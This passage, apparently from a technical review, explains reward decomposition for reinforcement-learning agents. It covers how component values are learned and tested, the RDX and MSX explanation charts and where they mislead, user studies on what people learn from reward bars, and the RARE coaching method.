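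1. Give the critic one output for each component.
2. Update each output with the method's usual rule, using that component's reward in place of the total.
3. Add the outputs together, and train the actor on the sum.

Every component takes its next action from the same actor, so the values all describe one policy, which avoids HRA's error. That policy is partly random during training, but MacGlashan and colleagues removed the randomness when they tested their agents. As with drSARSA, the learned values may therefore not exactly match the behaviour users see.

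They applied the recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular method that also rewards the actor for varying its choices, and treated this bonus as an extra component. The simplest version performed clearly worse than ordinary SAC, so they made two changes to fix it.

One change was to how SAC uses its two critics. SAC takes the lower of their estimates, because critics tend to overestimate. Suppose one critic predicts 80 for arriving and −10 for crashing, a total of 70, and the other predicts 75 and −3, a total of 72. Taking the lower figure for each component gives 75 and −10, a total of 65, lower than either critic's. The improved version, SAC-D, instead uses both figures from the critic with the lower total, which here are 80 and −10.

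The other change dealt with components whose updates would change the shared weights in conflicting ways. It used an existing technique called CAGrad, which calculates the update that most helps whichever component would otherwise improve least. With both changes, the agent slightly outperformed ordinary SAC across eight simulated control tasks, though its scores varied more. CAGrad made training much slower. On a walking task, SAC completed 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad only 26.

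Without CAGrad, SAC-D did badly on Ant, a task with a four-legged robot. When an episode ends early, all future rewards and penalties are cut off at once. This rarely happens in Ant, so the critic had few examples to learn from, and its errors on them were large enough to disrupt training. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that ordinary SAC was less affected because rewards and penalties partly cancel in the total. Splitting a reward can therefore make learning harder, even though the total is unchanged.

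### Systems from 2025 and 2026

Several recent systems use component values to train agents but not to explain their decisions. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) gives the critic one output for each reward component. When the updates for two components conflict, the method removes the part of the lower-priority update that opposes the higher-priority one. Its critic estimates the value of each state but not of each action, so it has no values for actions the robot didn't take and couldn't be used directly to explain why the robot rejected them.

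*Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) trains an agent to reach a sequence of goals. Its critic estimates the return from each goal separately and adds up the results, which lets a small network handle sequences of any length. The paper cites Juozapaitis and colleagues to justify the sum. *VaDar* (2026) uses a critic with a shared network and one output for each subgoal, so that what the network learns about one subgoal can help with the others. Using outputs like these to explain an agent would first require checking that they are all based on the same next action.

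*Strategy Masking* (2025) uses component values to control an agent, by hiding some of them when it chooses an action. If we hid the crash value on the road with the stalled lorry, the car would compare arrival values of 82.8 and 81 and keep its lane. But the remaining values would still describe the original, careful driver, so on a longer trip, a car that kept ignoring crashes would arrive less often than they predict. MacGlashan and colleagues give a similar warning about changing component weights after training.

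*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) still aims at explanation, but forecasts rewards or events separately for each future time step. It can do this for both chosen and rejected actions, and it includes a proof that its learning method converges. Kim and colleagues split an agent's values by both time and component.

### Testing the learned values

The designer has to test the value of each component, because an agent can score well and have the correct total even when its component values are wrong. For example, 7 for type A and 3 for type B give the same total as 10 and 0.

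The most direct test is to run the agent from a saved state. It takes the action being tested and then follows its greedy policy to the end of the episode, while the designer adds up the discounted rewards of each type. The averages over many runs should match the component values. In the worked example, going on would yield 10 of A and none of B, but HRA predicts 10 of each. The test should include actions that the agent normally rejects, because explanations compare those with the chosen one. If the values match only when exploration is on, they describe the training policy.

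MacGlashan and colleagues found a fault in a Lunar Lander agent this way. The agent's landing value stayed flat near the end of an episode when it should have risen. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward, and the agent's inputs don't change during the wait, so they didn't indicate how close the reward was. The predictions became more accurate after the researchers added an input for how long the rocket had been still.

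A designer who can't restart the task from a saved state can use recorded steps to compare Q_c(s,a) with r_c + γ·Q_c(s′,a⁺), where a⁺ is the action with the highest total value in s′. The average gap should be close to zero for every component. In the example, HRA's B value for going on is 10, but the B value of L, the next action, is 0. Small persistent gaps also matter, because with γ = 0.99, a gap of 0.1 on every step of a long episode adds up to an error of about 10.

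Some errors are visible without any data. A fuel penalty can't have a positive value, and a landing bonus of 100 that the agent can earn only once can't be worth more than 100. These limits would not catch HRA's error in the worked example, because 10 is a possible value for A or B alone, but a joint limit would, since the agent can't collect both. Likewise, a Lunar Lander episode can end in a landing or a crash but not both. If the landing value is 90 and the crash value is −60, they imply chances of at least 90% and 60%, so at least one of the values must be wrong.

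## Explaining a choice between two actions

Component values describe one action at a time, but people usually want to know why an agent chose one action over another, such as why the car swerved when it could have kept its lane. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a 2009 finding by Lim and colleagues that "why" and "why not" are the explanations people ask for most. Juozapaitis and colleagues answer such questions with a full list of the differences between two actions and a shorter list of those that settle the choice.

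### The full list of differences

A reward difference explanation (RDX) compares two actions in the same state by subtracting their component values:

Δ_c(s,a₁,a₂) = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂).

A positive difference favours a₁ and a negative one favours a₂. The differences add up to the agent's overall preference, Q(s,a₁) − Q(s,a₂). The earlier figures for swerving on the stalled-lorry road, −1.8 for arrival and +7.2 for crashing, form an RDX. Designers usually draw the differences as bars above and below a zero line. In the software that Juozapaitis and colleagues built, a developer steps through a saved run, picks two actions at any point and sees their bars.

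Two bars are easy to read, but many tasks need more. Suppose a driverless taxi chooses the ring road over a route through town. The ring road is more reliable, safer and smoother, but longer.

| Component | Ring road minus town route |
|---|---|
| Goal | +12 |
| Safety | +7 |
| Comfort | +2 |
| Fuel | −9 |
| Time | −4 |
| Noise | −1 |
| Total | +7 |

### The short list

A minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) shortens this list. It has a positive half, MSX⁺, and a negative half, MSX⁻. To find the positive half, we first add up everything that counts against the preferred action. This is the disadvantage:

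d = Σ |Δ_c|, over the components with Δ_c < 0.

For the taxi, d = 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. MSX⁺ is the smallest set of components whose differences add up to more than that:

MSX⁺ = the smallest set M such that Σ_{c∈M} Δ_c > d.

We can find it greedily by sorting the positive differences from largest to smallest and adding them up until the total exceeds d. Goal alone gives 12, which is too little, but goal and safety together give 19, so they make up MSX⁺. This procedure always finds a smallest possible set, because if the k largest differences don't add up to more than d, no other k differences will.

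The negative half shows why every reason in MSX⁺ is needed. We drop the smallest reason from MSX⁺ and add up the rest, which gives the "just-insufficient advantage":

v = Σ_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c − min_{c∈MSX⁺} Δ_c.

MSX⁻ is the smallest set of disadvantages that outweighs v:

MSX⁻ = the smallest set M such that Σ_{c∈M} (−Δ_c) > v.

Here v = 19 − 7 = 12. The fuel disadvantage of 9 is less than v, but fuel and time together total 13, so MSX⁻ consists of fuel and time. Without safety, these two disadvantages would outweigh the goal advantage of 12. The explanation leaves out comfort and noise, so the passenger has only four bars to read.

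Minimal sufficient explanations are older than reward decomposition. Khan, Poupart and Black proposed them for planning problems in 2009, but assumed that anything left out of the explanation took its worst possible value. Juozapaitis and colleagues point out that this assumption leads to longer explanations, and their own version uses the values that the agent predicted. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) uses the RDX and MSX for agents that adjust video compression in virtual and augmented reality.

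### Where the short list misleads

If one advantage outweighs all the disadvantages combined, v is zero and MSX⁻ contains only the largest disadvantage. Suppose an action gains 10 on one component and loses 1 on each of nine others. The MSX shows +10 against −1, which makes the decision look easy, although the real margin is only 1. Showing the total next to the bars would prevent this misunderstanding.

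A small change in the values can also change the MSX abruptly. If the taxi's goal difference were 13.9, MSX⁺ would be goal and safety, and MSX⁻ would be fuel, time and noise. At 14.1, goal alone would be sufficient, and the explanation would shrink from five bars to two. Learned values can easily be wrong by 0.2, so two training runs could produce agents that make the same choice for nearly the same reasons but have very different MSXs.

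Developers also need to handle the case in which every difference is positive. Juozapaitis and colleagues write that both halves of the MSX are then empty, which indicates that the preferred action is better in every respect. Under their formula, however, the positive half contains the largest reason, because its sum must be strictly greater than the disadvantage, which is 0. The negative half has no solution, since there are no disadvantages to outweigh v. The simplest remedy is to check for this case first and tell the user that the action is better on every component.

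### Shaping rewards in Lunar Lander

Juozapaitis and colleagues used these charts to examine their Lunar Lander agents. In one state near the landing pad, the drDQN agent preferred firing the main engine to doing nothing. The MSX mainly contained the shaping rewards for speed and for distance from the pad, although the researchers had expected the crash penalty to matter most there. The rewards for what the designer ultimately wants, such as a safe landing, had little effect on the choice. The researchers report that this was generally true at other points and for the drSARSA agent, but they don't say how many decisions they checked.

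The bars show what changes if the agent takes a different action now and then goes back to its usual policy. One frame of delay rarely causes a crash, so the crash bar can be short even if the agent takes crashes into account. Suppose that doing nothing for one frame postpones braking that earns 50 points of shaping reward. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.99, the delay reduces the value of that reward by 0.5. If the delay also makes a crash 0.1 percentage points more likely, it adds only about 0.1 to the expected crash penalty. The speed bar would be five times as long as the crash bar, even though both actions almost always end in the same safe landing.

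The developer should conclude that the shaping rewards control the agent's moment-to-moment choices, so mistakes in them will affect its behaviour. These agents landed safely and consistently, which suggests that the shaping rewards and the landing reward mostly favoured the same actions, though they might not on different terrain. To check, the developer could find recorded states in which the landing, crash and fuel values alone would favour another action, then run both actions to see which turns out better. The developer could also retrain the agent with weaker shaping and see whether it still lands. The chart doesn't show which reward to change or by how much. Milani and colleagues similarly say that reward-based explanations in general need further steps before people can act on them.

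Other agents may depend less on shaping. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, examined a lander that was falling fast and rotating clockwise. Their agent preferred the main engine to the left engine, and the difference in predicted safe landings was enough to explain this. When they compared the main engine with doing nothing, the MSX contained only speed. The explanation therefore depends on the alternative action as well as the state, so a developer should look at many pairs of actions before deciding what drives an agent.

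### What the bars leave out

Each component value combines the size of a reward, its probability and its delay. The crash value of −7.2 for keeping the lane comes from an 8% chance of losing 100 on the second step. A certain loss of 8 on the same step, such as from a scratched bumper, would also have a value of −7.2. The bar would look the same in both cases, although a passenger might accept the scratch but not an 8% chance of a crash.

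An RDX doesn't show when rewards arrive, even when their timing determines the choice. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone that can fly down to collect four coins worth 1 point each, or up to reach a treasure chest worth 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, the coins are worth 3.52 and the chest 3.26, so the drone flies down. An RDX would show +3.52 for coins and −3.26 for treasure. A user might conclude that the coins give more points, when both paths give 4 and the drone gets the coins sooner.

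Subtraction also hides risks that the two actions share. If both of the taxi's routes had the same 30% chance of an accident at the same point in the trip, the safety bar would be zero. Listing each action's component values beside the differences would show this risk.

Finally, the bars don't show which features of the situation mattered. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* argues that rewards alone are usually an incomplete explanation because they aren't linked to state variables. Its method adds the variables that trigger each reward. Lu and colleagues' masks and the saliency maps that some researchers show with the bars address the same gap.

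### Adding the timing

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, a 2025 paper by Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, supplies the missing timing and some of the missing probabilities. For each future step h, the method predicts an expected future outcome O_h(s,a), which is what the agent can expect at that step if it takes action a now and then follows its policy. If the outcome is the reward, the predictions add up to the action value:

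Q(s,a) = O₀(s,a) + γ·O₁(s,a) + γ²·O₂(s,a) + …

The outcome can also be one reward component or an event such as a crash. For a crash, O_h is the probability of crashing at step h. On the stalled-lorry road, the chart for keeping the lane would show a 92% chance of arriving and an 8% chance of crashing on the second step. The chart for swerving would show a 100% chance of arriving on the third step.

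To learn these predictions, the method estimates the total outcome over the next step, the next two steps and so on up to a chosen limit, H. Each estimate has the target

o + γ·Q_{h−1}(s′,a′),

where o is the outcome just observed, Q_{h−1} is the estimate for one step fewer, and a′ comes from the policy that the user wants explained. The difference between two successive totals, Q_{h+1} − Q_h, is the contribution of step h, and dividing it by γ^h gives O_h. As with drQ, a′ doesn't have to be the action taken in the data, so the method can learn from exploratory behaviour and still describe the final policy.

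The chart omits everything after step H. Ruggeri and colleagues show that, for outcomes between −1 and 1, the missing part of the value is at most γ^H/(1 − γ). With H = 30, this bound is about 0.4 if γ is 0.9 but 74 if γ is 0.99. In long tasks, the chart could therefore leave out most of what determines the choice.

The researchers tested the method on a modified version of Taxi, a standard grid task. The taxi earns 10 for picking up a passenger and 20 for dropping them off, and loses 1 for each move and 100 for running out of fuel. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of leaving the taxi stuck in traffic.

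One comparison varied only the taxi's fuel level. With 10 units, the taxi would most likely pick up the passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off around step 9 or 10, without refuelling. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and pick up the passenger from about step 18 onwards. The chart for 10 units also showed some risk of running out of fuel at step 10. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that a designer who saw this could encourage refuelling by adjusting the penalty for failure.

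In another state, the policy preferred moving south to moving east. Moving south led to an early pickup and drop-off, most likely at steps 2 and 7, but also to a roughly 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. Moving east led to the gas station first, but the expected penalty for running out was similar by that point. An RDX would have shown only a short bar for this penalty because the two risks nearly cancel, so a user could have missed a serious danger in the preferred action.

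To measure accuracy, Ruggeri and colleagues compared the predictions with exact values for states from 10,000 episodes and repeated the test over ten training runs. The average squared error was below 0.0006 for every event, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability. The largest errors were much bigger, especially for rejected actions, where the worst error in the probability of failure averaged 0.34 across the runs. That is enough to change the expected penalty at a single step by 34 points. They conclude that the explanations are reliable, which is fair for most of the charts, but people who ask "why not?" are asking about the rejected actions, which have the largest errors.

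Taxi is small enough for a table of values, but Towers and colleagues developed a similar method for neural networks, which splits the total reward by time but not by type. They retrained existing Atari agents to predict each of the next 40 rewards separately and found little loss of performance. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, they compared firing with doing nothing. The predicted reward came slightly sooner for firing, and after that the predictions for the two actions were almost the same. The agent would probably have fired a moment later anyway, which a single total for each action could not have shown.

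Neither paper tested its charts on people or compared them with an RDX. Saulières's survey includes 238 papers that fall directly within explainable reinforcement learning, and only 55 of them compared their explanations with those of another method in the field.

### Whether the bars give the agent's reasons

It is tempting to read an RDX as the agent's reasons for its choice. The bars are learned estimates, and they account for the choice only if the agent used them to make it. Lin and colleagues call an explanation "sound" if its weighted differences add up to the agent's actual preference:

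Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) = Σ_c w_c·Δ_c(s,a,b).

A drDQN agent meets this condition with every weight equal to 1, because it acts on the sum of its component values. An agent trained only on the total reward may not meet it. A designer could train a second network to forecast that agent's crashes and arrivals. Even very accurate forecasts would describe the consequences of the agent's choice but would not show what the choice was based on, because the agent did not use them to choose.

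The condition can also hold for rewards that don't add up, such as the delivery robot's 10 points for a parcel that is both on time and undamaged. Lin and colleagues built agents that predict several quantities and learn a function that combines them into one value. Suppose one action gives the parcel a 0.9 chance of arriving on time and a 0.9 chance of arriving undamaged, while another gives 0.5 and 0.8. If the chances are independent, the values are 8.1 and 4, a difference of 4.1. Integrated gradients moves gradually from one pair of predictions to the other and records how much each quantity contributes to the change in value. It attributes 3.4 of the difference to arriving on time and the other 0.7 to arriving undamaged, and an MSX can then be calculated as usual.

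Explaining an actor-critic agent's choice this way requires more caution. Towers and colleagues note that DQN uses its value estimates to choose actions, whereas PPO and TD3, two popular actor-critic algorithms, use theirs for learning. The actor can therefore choose an action that the critic rates lower than the alternative, in which case the differences in the RDX add up to a negative number. Even when the sum is positive, the bars show how the critic compares the actions, which may not be how the policy chose between them. A designer can at least check how often the policy's choice has the highest total before presenting the bars as an explanation.

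If the agent does act on the sum, the bars can explain its choice and still be wrong about what will happen. HRA agents are an extreme case because they act on values that no single policy could achieve. Lin and colleagues found subtler errors in Cart Pole, where an agent moves a cart left and right to balance a pole. When the cart was near the right edge of the track, the agent correctly pushed left, and the chart showed the cart's position as the main reason. In the mirror image of that state, near the left edge, the agent still preferred to push left, and the chart gave the pole's angle as the reason. Lin and colleagues concluded that the agent had not learned how important the left edge was, probably because it had rarely been there in training.

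Lin and colleagues found a similar error in a strategy game built on *StarCraft II*. The agent had enough resources to stop a large attack in the bottom lane but spent almost nothing on defence, and it lost. The chart showed that the agent predicted a bigger benefit from attacking in the top lane later. The agent had probably never lost to an attack like the one in the bottom lane during training, so the researchers recommended training it against more varied opponents.

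These charts were useful to developers because they revealed the agents' mistaken estimates. A passenger who read the same bars as a forecast would believe those estimates. A designer should therefore test the component values of both actions with the saved-state runs described earlier before showing an RDX to passengers.

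## Testing what users learn from the explanations

Even accurate bars can leave people with a wrong idea of the agent. To find out what users learn, researchers have asked them to do four kinds of task:

- describe how the agent makes its decisions
- predict its next action
- name its priorities, by saying which of two rewards counts for more
- rate the explanation, or their confidence in their own answers

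People can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Suppose a passenger thinks the car earns points for changing lanes. She will correctly predict that it swerves around the stalled lorry, so her score on a prediction test would suggest that she understands the car. Her mistake would show if the researcher asked her to describe the car's aims, or to predict what it does on an empty road, where she would wrongly expect it to change lanes.

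### The tank game experiment

In September and October 2018, researchers at Oregon State University ran an experiment with 124 people who had never taken an AI course. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* presented the first results. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) added workload measurements and a closer study of how people made their predictions.

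The researchers built a simple strategy game in which the agent controls a tank with an object in each of the four quadrants around it. The objects are forts, towns, cities and other tanks, and each is either an enemy or a friend. On every turn, the agent has to attack one of them. When it destroys one, it moves to a new map and keeps its remaining health. Its reward has six components, one for damaging and one for destroying each of three kinds of target: enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns and cities.

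The researchers assigned sessions at random to four groups of about 30 people each.

| Group | What people saw in addition to the game |
|---|---|
| Control | Nothing |
| Saliency | Maps highlighting the objects that most affected the agent's predictions |
| Rewards | Six reward bars for each of the four possible actions |
| Everything | Both the maps and the bars |

All four groups followed the agent through the same 14 decisions. At each one, people predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw what it did, along with their group's explanation. After the last decision, they described how the agent worked and rated how demanding the task had been.

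### Describing the agent

The researchers scored the descriptions by giving 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it maximises its score, it attacks enemies and not friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. They added up to 10 points for each subtler observation and deducted up to 15 for each mistake.

We can use the published test statistics to calculate how far apart the groups' means were. For two groups of nearly equal size, the difference, measured in standard deviations, is 2√(F/N), where F is the test statistic and N is the total number of people.

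| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Everything and control | 0.74 | 0.005 |
| All who saw reward bars and all who didn't | 0.46 | 0.012 |
| All who saw saliency maps and all who didn't | 0.31 | 0.086 |

The first gap is about 23 points. Neither the bars alone nor the maps alone produced a significant improvement over the control group.

Part of the gain from the bars may come from how the researchers introduced them. They told people that the bars were the AI's prediction of its future score, and people earned 25 points for saying that the agent maximises its score. Of the 46 people who said this, 36 had seen the bars. That difference alone adds about 10 points to the average for people who saw bars, which is probably most of their advantage. They did learn something true about the agent, but a single sentence could have taught them the same thing.

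The groups with bars also contained more engineering students (59% and 66%, compared with 39% in each of the others). This probably mattered less, because studying engineering barely correlated with scores overall (0.08).

The saliency maps and the bars seem to have drawn attention to different things. Nine of the 13 people who mentioned that the agent looks ahead had seen bars, and 10 of the 15 who noticed that it became reckless when it was about to die had seen saliency maps.

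### An unwarranted fear of penalties

The agent's bars often showed large penalties for harming friendly units, even for actions that attacked an enemy. Yet after training, the agent never seemed to attack a friend unless the map left it no other choice. Anderson and colleagues call this the agent's "paranoia". Only eight participants noticed it, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars made no difference, there would be about a 0.3% chance that all eight came from the half of participants who saw them.

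The researchers traced the fault to the learning rule. The agent learned its values with drSARSA, so even after exploration stopped, those values reflected the reward lost through random moves. At the end of training, the agent still explored on one turn in ten, and some of its random attacks hit friends.

These penalties can be large. Suppose half the objects on every map are friendly, so that 5% of turns end in a random attack on a friend. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.9, future turns have a total weight of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 if the game never ends. The expected penalty is then 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 times the penalty for one attack, although the trained agent would never make these random attacks. Retraining the agent with drQ, which leaves random moves out of its targets, would test this diagnosis. Some of the expected penalty would probably remain, because the agent has to attack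 a friend on a map with only friendly objects.

The bars therefore helped a few non-experts find a real fault in the learned values. But more than 50 people saw the same bars and didn't mention the fault. A user who trusted the bars would expect the agent to attack its friends regularly.

### Aims that the agent did not have

Some people described aims that the agent did not have. Under the marking scheme, an answer lost 15 points for saying that the agent protected its own tank as much as possible, and 15 for giving a wrong overall objective, such as reducing threats or attacking the nearest object. It lost 5 points for saying that the agent protected its friends. Anderson and colleagues give examples of these mistakes but do not report how often they occurred.

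None of the six reward components covers the agent's own health, so someone who thinks the agent earns reward for staying healthy has added an imagined component to the reward. Health can still affect the agent's choices, because a tank that survives longer can earn more points. The reward does include harm to friendly forts, so a person who says that the agent protects its friends is right that this harm counts, but overestimates how much it affects the agent's behaviour.

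The instructions may have caused the mistake about health. According to the game's published rules, the agent loses points when it takes damage, but no reward component includes this penalty. Anyone who believed the rules could reasonably conclude that the agent protects itself, and would have lost 15 points for writing that.

Enemy tanks raise the same problem. The rules award points for damaging any enemy, but the list of reward components doesn't include one for damaging tanks. The agent ignored enemy tanks unless no other enemy was left, which surprised most participants. Researchers should check whether a user read about a component in the instructions before concluding that the user imagined it.

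### Predicting the next action

Reward bars did not make people consistently better at predicting what the agent would do. Accuracy varied widely between decisions, and no group improved during the session.

| Decisions | Result |
|---|---|
| 2, 3, 5 and 13 | At least 75% of the control group predicted correctly without an explanation |
| 6, 9 and 11 | The control group did best and the everything group did worst |
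| 10 and 12 | The everything group did best, but no group beat random guessing (25%) |
| 4 and 7 | The two groups with reward bars did best, but accuracy was low |

At decisions 4 and 7, the agent attacked another enemy and left a tank free to threaten a friend. Only 19 people predicted this at decision 4, and about two-thirds of them had seen reward bars. The bars may have helped here because the agent's choice involved a trade-off between rewards.

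The reasons people gave suggest why the bars didn't help more often. Those in the rewards group often tried to work out what the next set of bars would look like, on average 3.5 times over the 14 decisions, compared with 1.0 in the saliency group. They also referred to the current state of the game less often than the control group did (9.1 times compared with 11.6). At decision 10, where the researchers think the agent's own health may have been important, everyone in the rewards group predicted wrongly.

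The extra information also made the task more tiring. People who saw bars reported more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps, by about half a standard deviation (p = 0.007). The everything group had 24 bars to consider, each with five saliency maps. Its members ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined, even though everyone had at least eight minutes per decision. They also felt more time pressure than the separate effects of bars and maps would predict. The researchers suggest letting people request explanations when they need them.

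### Naming an agent's priorities

Septon and colleagues tested a narrower kind of understanding in two online studies. They asked people to compare pairs of rewards, such as those for speeding up and for driving in the right-hand lane, and say which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent. Each person's score was the fraction of correct answers.

The studies also tested HIGHLIGHTS, a method that summarises an agent's behaviour by picking out the moments when its choice matters most. In the driving study, the importance of a state was the gap in value between the best and worst actions:

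I(s) = max_a Q(s,a) − min_a Q(s,a).

The *Pac-Man* study used the gap between the best and second-best actions, because some of the game's actions are redundant. For comparison, other participants saw moments sampled at random from recorded runs. Each study had four groups, and each group saw one type of summary, with or without reward bars.

The driving study had 127 participants and the *Pac-Man* study had 159, after the researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly. Participants judged either four driving agents or three *Pac-Man* agents, all trained to have different priorities.

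People who saw bars did better in both studies, whichever moments they saw (p < 0.02 for driving and p < 0.001 for *Pac-Man*). HIGHLIGHTS helped people without bars in *Pac-Man* (p = 0.002), but not in the driving study. HIGHLIGHTS made no significant overall difference in either study among people who saw bars.

Some cases were much harder than others. One driving agent earned 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. When people compared these two rewards, 55% of those who saw HIGHLIGHTS with bars answered correctly, as did 44% of those who saw random moments with bars. Without bars, the figures were 26% for HIGHLIGHTS and 18% for random moments. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%, so the videos alone may have misled people. The difference between 55% and 44% is too uncertain to show that HIGHLIGHTS helped.

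The groups with bars saw still images, while the others saw videos, so the groups differed in two ways. Still images leave out what happened before and after, but they give people more time to study a single decision.

A bigger problem is that "priority" can mean several things, so a passenger could reasonably give any of three answers for the road with the stalled lorry. Arriving and crashing have rewards of the same size, which suggests that they matter equally. Arriving looks more important in the component values for keeping the lane (82.8 and −7.2), but avoiding a crash looks more important in the RDX for swerving (−1.8 and +7.2).

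In the driving study, the training rewards determined the correct answers. They couldn't in *Pac-Man*, because the maze contains so many ordinary pills that an agent may concentrate on them even though each is worth little. The researchers determined each agent's preferences by watching full games and inspecting its Q-values. The reward bars display those same values, so people who saw them had some of the evidence used to set the correct answers. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task too well.

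### Adding videos of the rejected action

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, paired the bars with videos of what would have happened if the agent had taken its second-best action. In their method, COViz, the agent takes that action once and then follows its normal policy for seven steps. The video shows this path alongside the one the agent actually took.

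They tested it on three driving agents with the same rewards as three of Septon and colleagues' agents. In the first study, they analysed data from 115 people, each of whom saw one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw every type except the plain summary.

| Explanation | Correct, first study | Correct, second study | Satisfaction out of 7, first study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain video summary | 31% | Not tested | 5.40 |
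| COViz videos | 42% | 40% | 4.90 |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% | 5.06 |
| COViz videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% | 5.29 |

Combining bars with COViz videos did significantly better than either method alone in both studies, while the difference between the two methods was not significant. Participants in the second study always saw the combination last, so practice could have helped, but the first study didn't have this problem and its result was almost the same.

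Whether 45% is a good score depends on how many answers people could choose from. If "indifferent" was a third option, as in the earlier studies, guessing would give 33%. With only two answers, guessing would give 50%, and people with reward bars would have done worse than chance. Amitai and colleagues describe the result as better than random, which is consistent with three answers.

The combination helped most with an agent that earned 8 for being in the right-hand lane and 3 for changing lanes. This agent has to change lanes to reach the right-hand lane, so in a video either reward can seem to be the reason for the move. The bars show the two rewards separately, and the video shows where each action leads.

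People didn't prefer the explanation that helped them most. In the second study, 28 of the 49 participants ranked COViz first and 26 ranked the combination last, which one called too confusing. In the first study, average satisfaction was highest for the plain summary, which produced the fewest correct answers, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. Septon and colleagues had also found that better answers didn't come with clearly higher satisfaction or confidence. A designer who chose an explanation by asking users which they liked could easily pick a less helpful one.

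### Telling people the reward directly

Reward bars show the reward an agent expects in one situation, and users have to infer from them what the agent is rewarded for. A designer could instead tell users this directly, but neither Septon and colleagues nor Amitai and colleagues included a group that read the list of rewards. In the driving studies, a line such as "changing lanes 8, speed 1, right-hand lane 5" would have contained every answer for that agent.

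Sanneman and Shah pointed out in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) that researchers had no comprehensive way to assess how well people understand a reward. The two also knew of no experiment that had compared a broad set of reward explanations in several tasks. They then ran such a comparison, published as *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022). It used rewards of different complexity and several tests of understanding.

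Direct information about the reward worked well for both simple and complex rewards. As the number of features in the reward grew, people understood it less and reported a higher workload. Full or nearly full information was also associated with a higher workload. Abstractions, which simplify the reward, supported understanding better than anything except direct information, and for complex rewards they were associated with a lower workload and better user ratings. Grouping a long set of reward bars may therefore help users, despite the loss of detail.

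How harmful a simplified explanation appears to be depends partly on the test. In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff* (2023), people learned about rewards in a colour task from simplified explanations. The more an explanation distorted the reward, the worse people were at ranking the reward's features. However, their ability to pick the best demonstration was not significantly linked to distortion. Some people picked exactly the right one after a very uninformative explanation, so someone can recognise good behaviour without knowing what the reward contains.

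### Designing a better test

The clearest evidence from the studies is that reward bars help people name an agent's priorities, especially when people can also see the outcomes. The evidence that the bars improve people's descriptions is weaker because of the marking scheme, and the bars helped with predictions only in some situations. All the participants were non-experts, and the agents drove simulated cars or played simple games, so the results may not apply to engineers debugging a robot.

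Tests of priorities also miss important errors in a user's reward model. The questions name the components, so people can't leave one out or add one. The driving agents lost 3 points for a crash, but the bars showed only the three positive rewards. A participant could therefore have scored perfectly in either driving study without knowing that the agent was penalised for crashing.

A fuller test of reward decomposition could have these steps:

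1. Before and after the explanation, ask people to list everything they think earns or loses the agent points, without giving them options. Then ask how large each reward is.
2. Compare the lists with the true reward to find each person's missing, misweighted and imagined components.
3. Ask people to predict the agent's actions in new situations where a correct reward model and a common mistaken one lead to different choices, such as the empty road for the passenger who imagines a reward for changing lanes.
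4. Give one group a plain list of the rewards and their sizes, to check whether the bars add anything.
5. Record workload and satisfaction separately from accuracy.

The first step depends on whether people can put their beliefs into words, and asking the question may prompt them to invent a reward. When people do the task themselves, as in the studies by Tabrez and colleagues, their actions also provide evidence of their beliefs.

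## Estimating which components a user is missing

Tabrez and colleagues' 2019 system, Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE), is for a robot that works alongside a person. The robot watches what the person does, estimates which reward components they know about, and tells them about one they seem to be missing.

### What RARE assumes

RARE relies on four assumptions:

- The robot knows the true reward in full, already split into components.
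- The person plans rationally for the reward they believe in.
- The person knows how actions change the world, because the robot simulates them with the task's real transition function.
- The person either knows a component at its correct size or doesn't know about it at all.

The last assumption excludes misweighted and imagined components. In *An Explainable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Enabling Robots to Coach Humans*, their walk-through of the method, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes state it as a condition on rewards. The person may wrongly believe that a state is worth 0, but any nonzero reward they believe in must be correct. The paper also limits the method to sparse rewards, where most states carry no reward. With these limits, the robot has only a finite list of reward models to consider.

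### Comparing candidate reward models

RARE gives each component a yes-or-no "comprehension feature", which records whether the person knows about it. With n components, there are 2^n combinations of answers, and each one is a candidate for the user's reward model. The robot compares them as follows:

1. It trains a separate policy for each candidate, which earns as much of that candidate's reward as possible.
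2. It combines each policy with the transition function to build a hidden Markov model, a standard statistical model for sequences that an observer sees only indirectly. This gives the probability of moving from one state to another for someone who follows that policy.
3. As the person acts, it calculates the likelihood of their actions under each candidate, which is the probability that someone with that reward model would have acted this way.
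4. It uses the likelihoods to estimate which reward model the person has.

In Tabrez and colleagues' small grid, an exit in the top left corner gives a reward of 10 and an exit in the top right gives 100. A person starts at the bottom, between the exits. If the person walks straight up, the robot can't infer anything, since that is a sensible start for either exit. Turning left suggests that the person doesn't know about the reward of 100.

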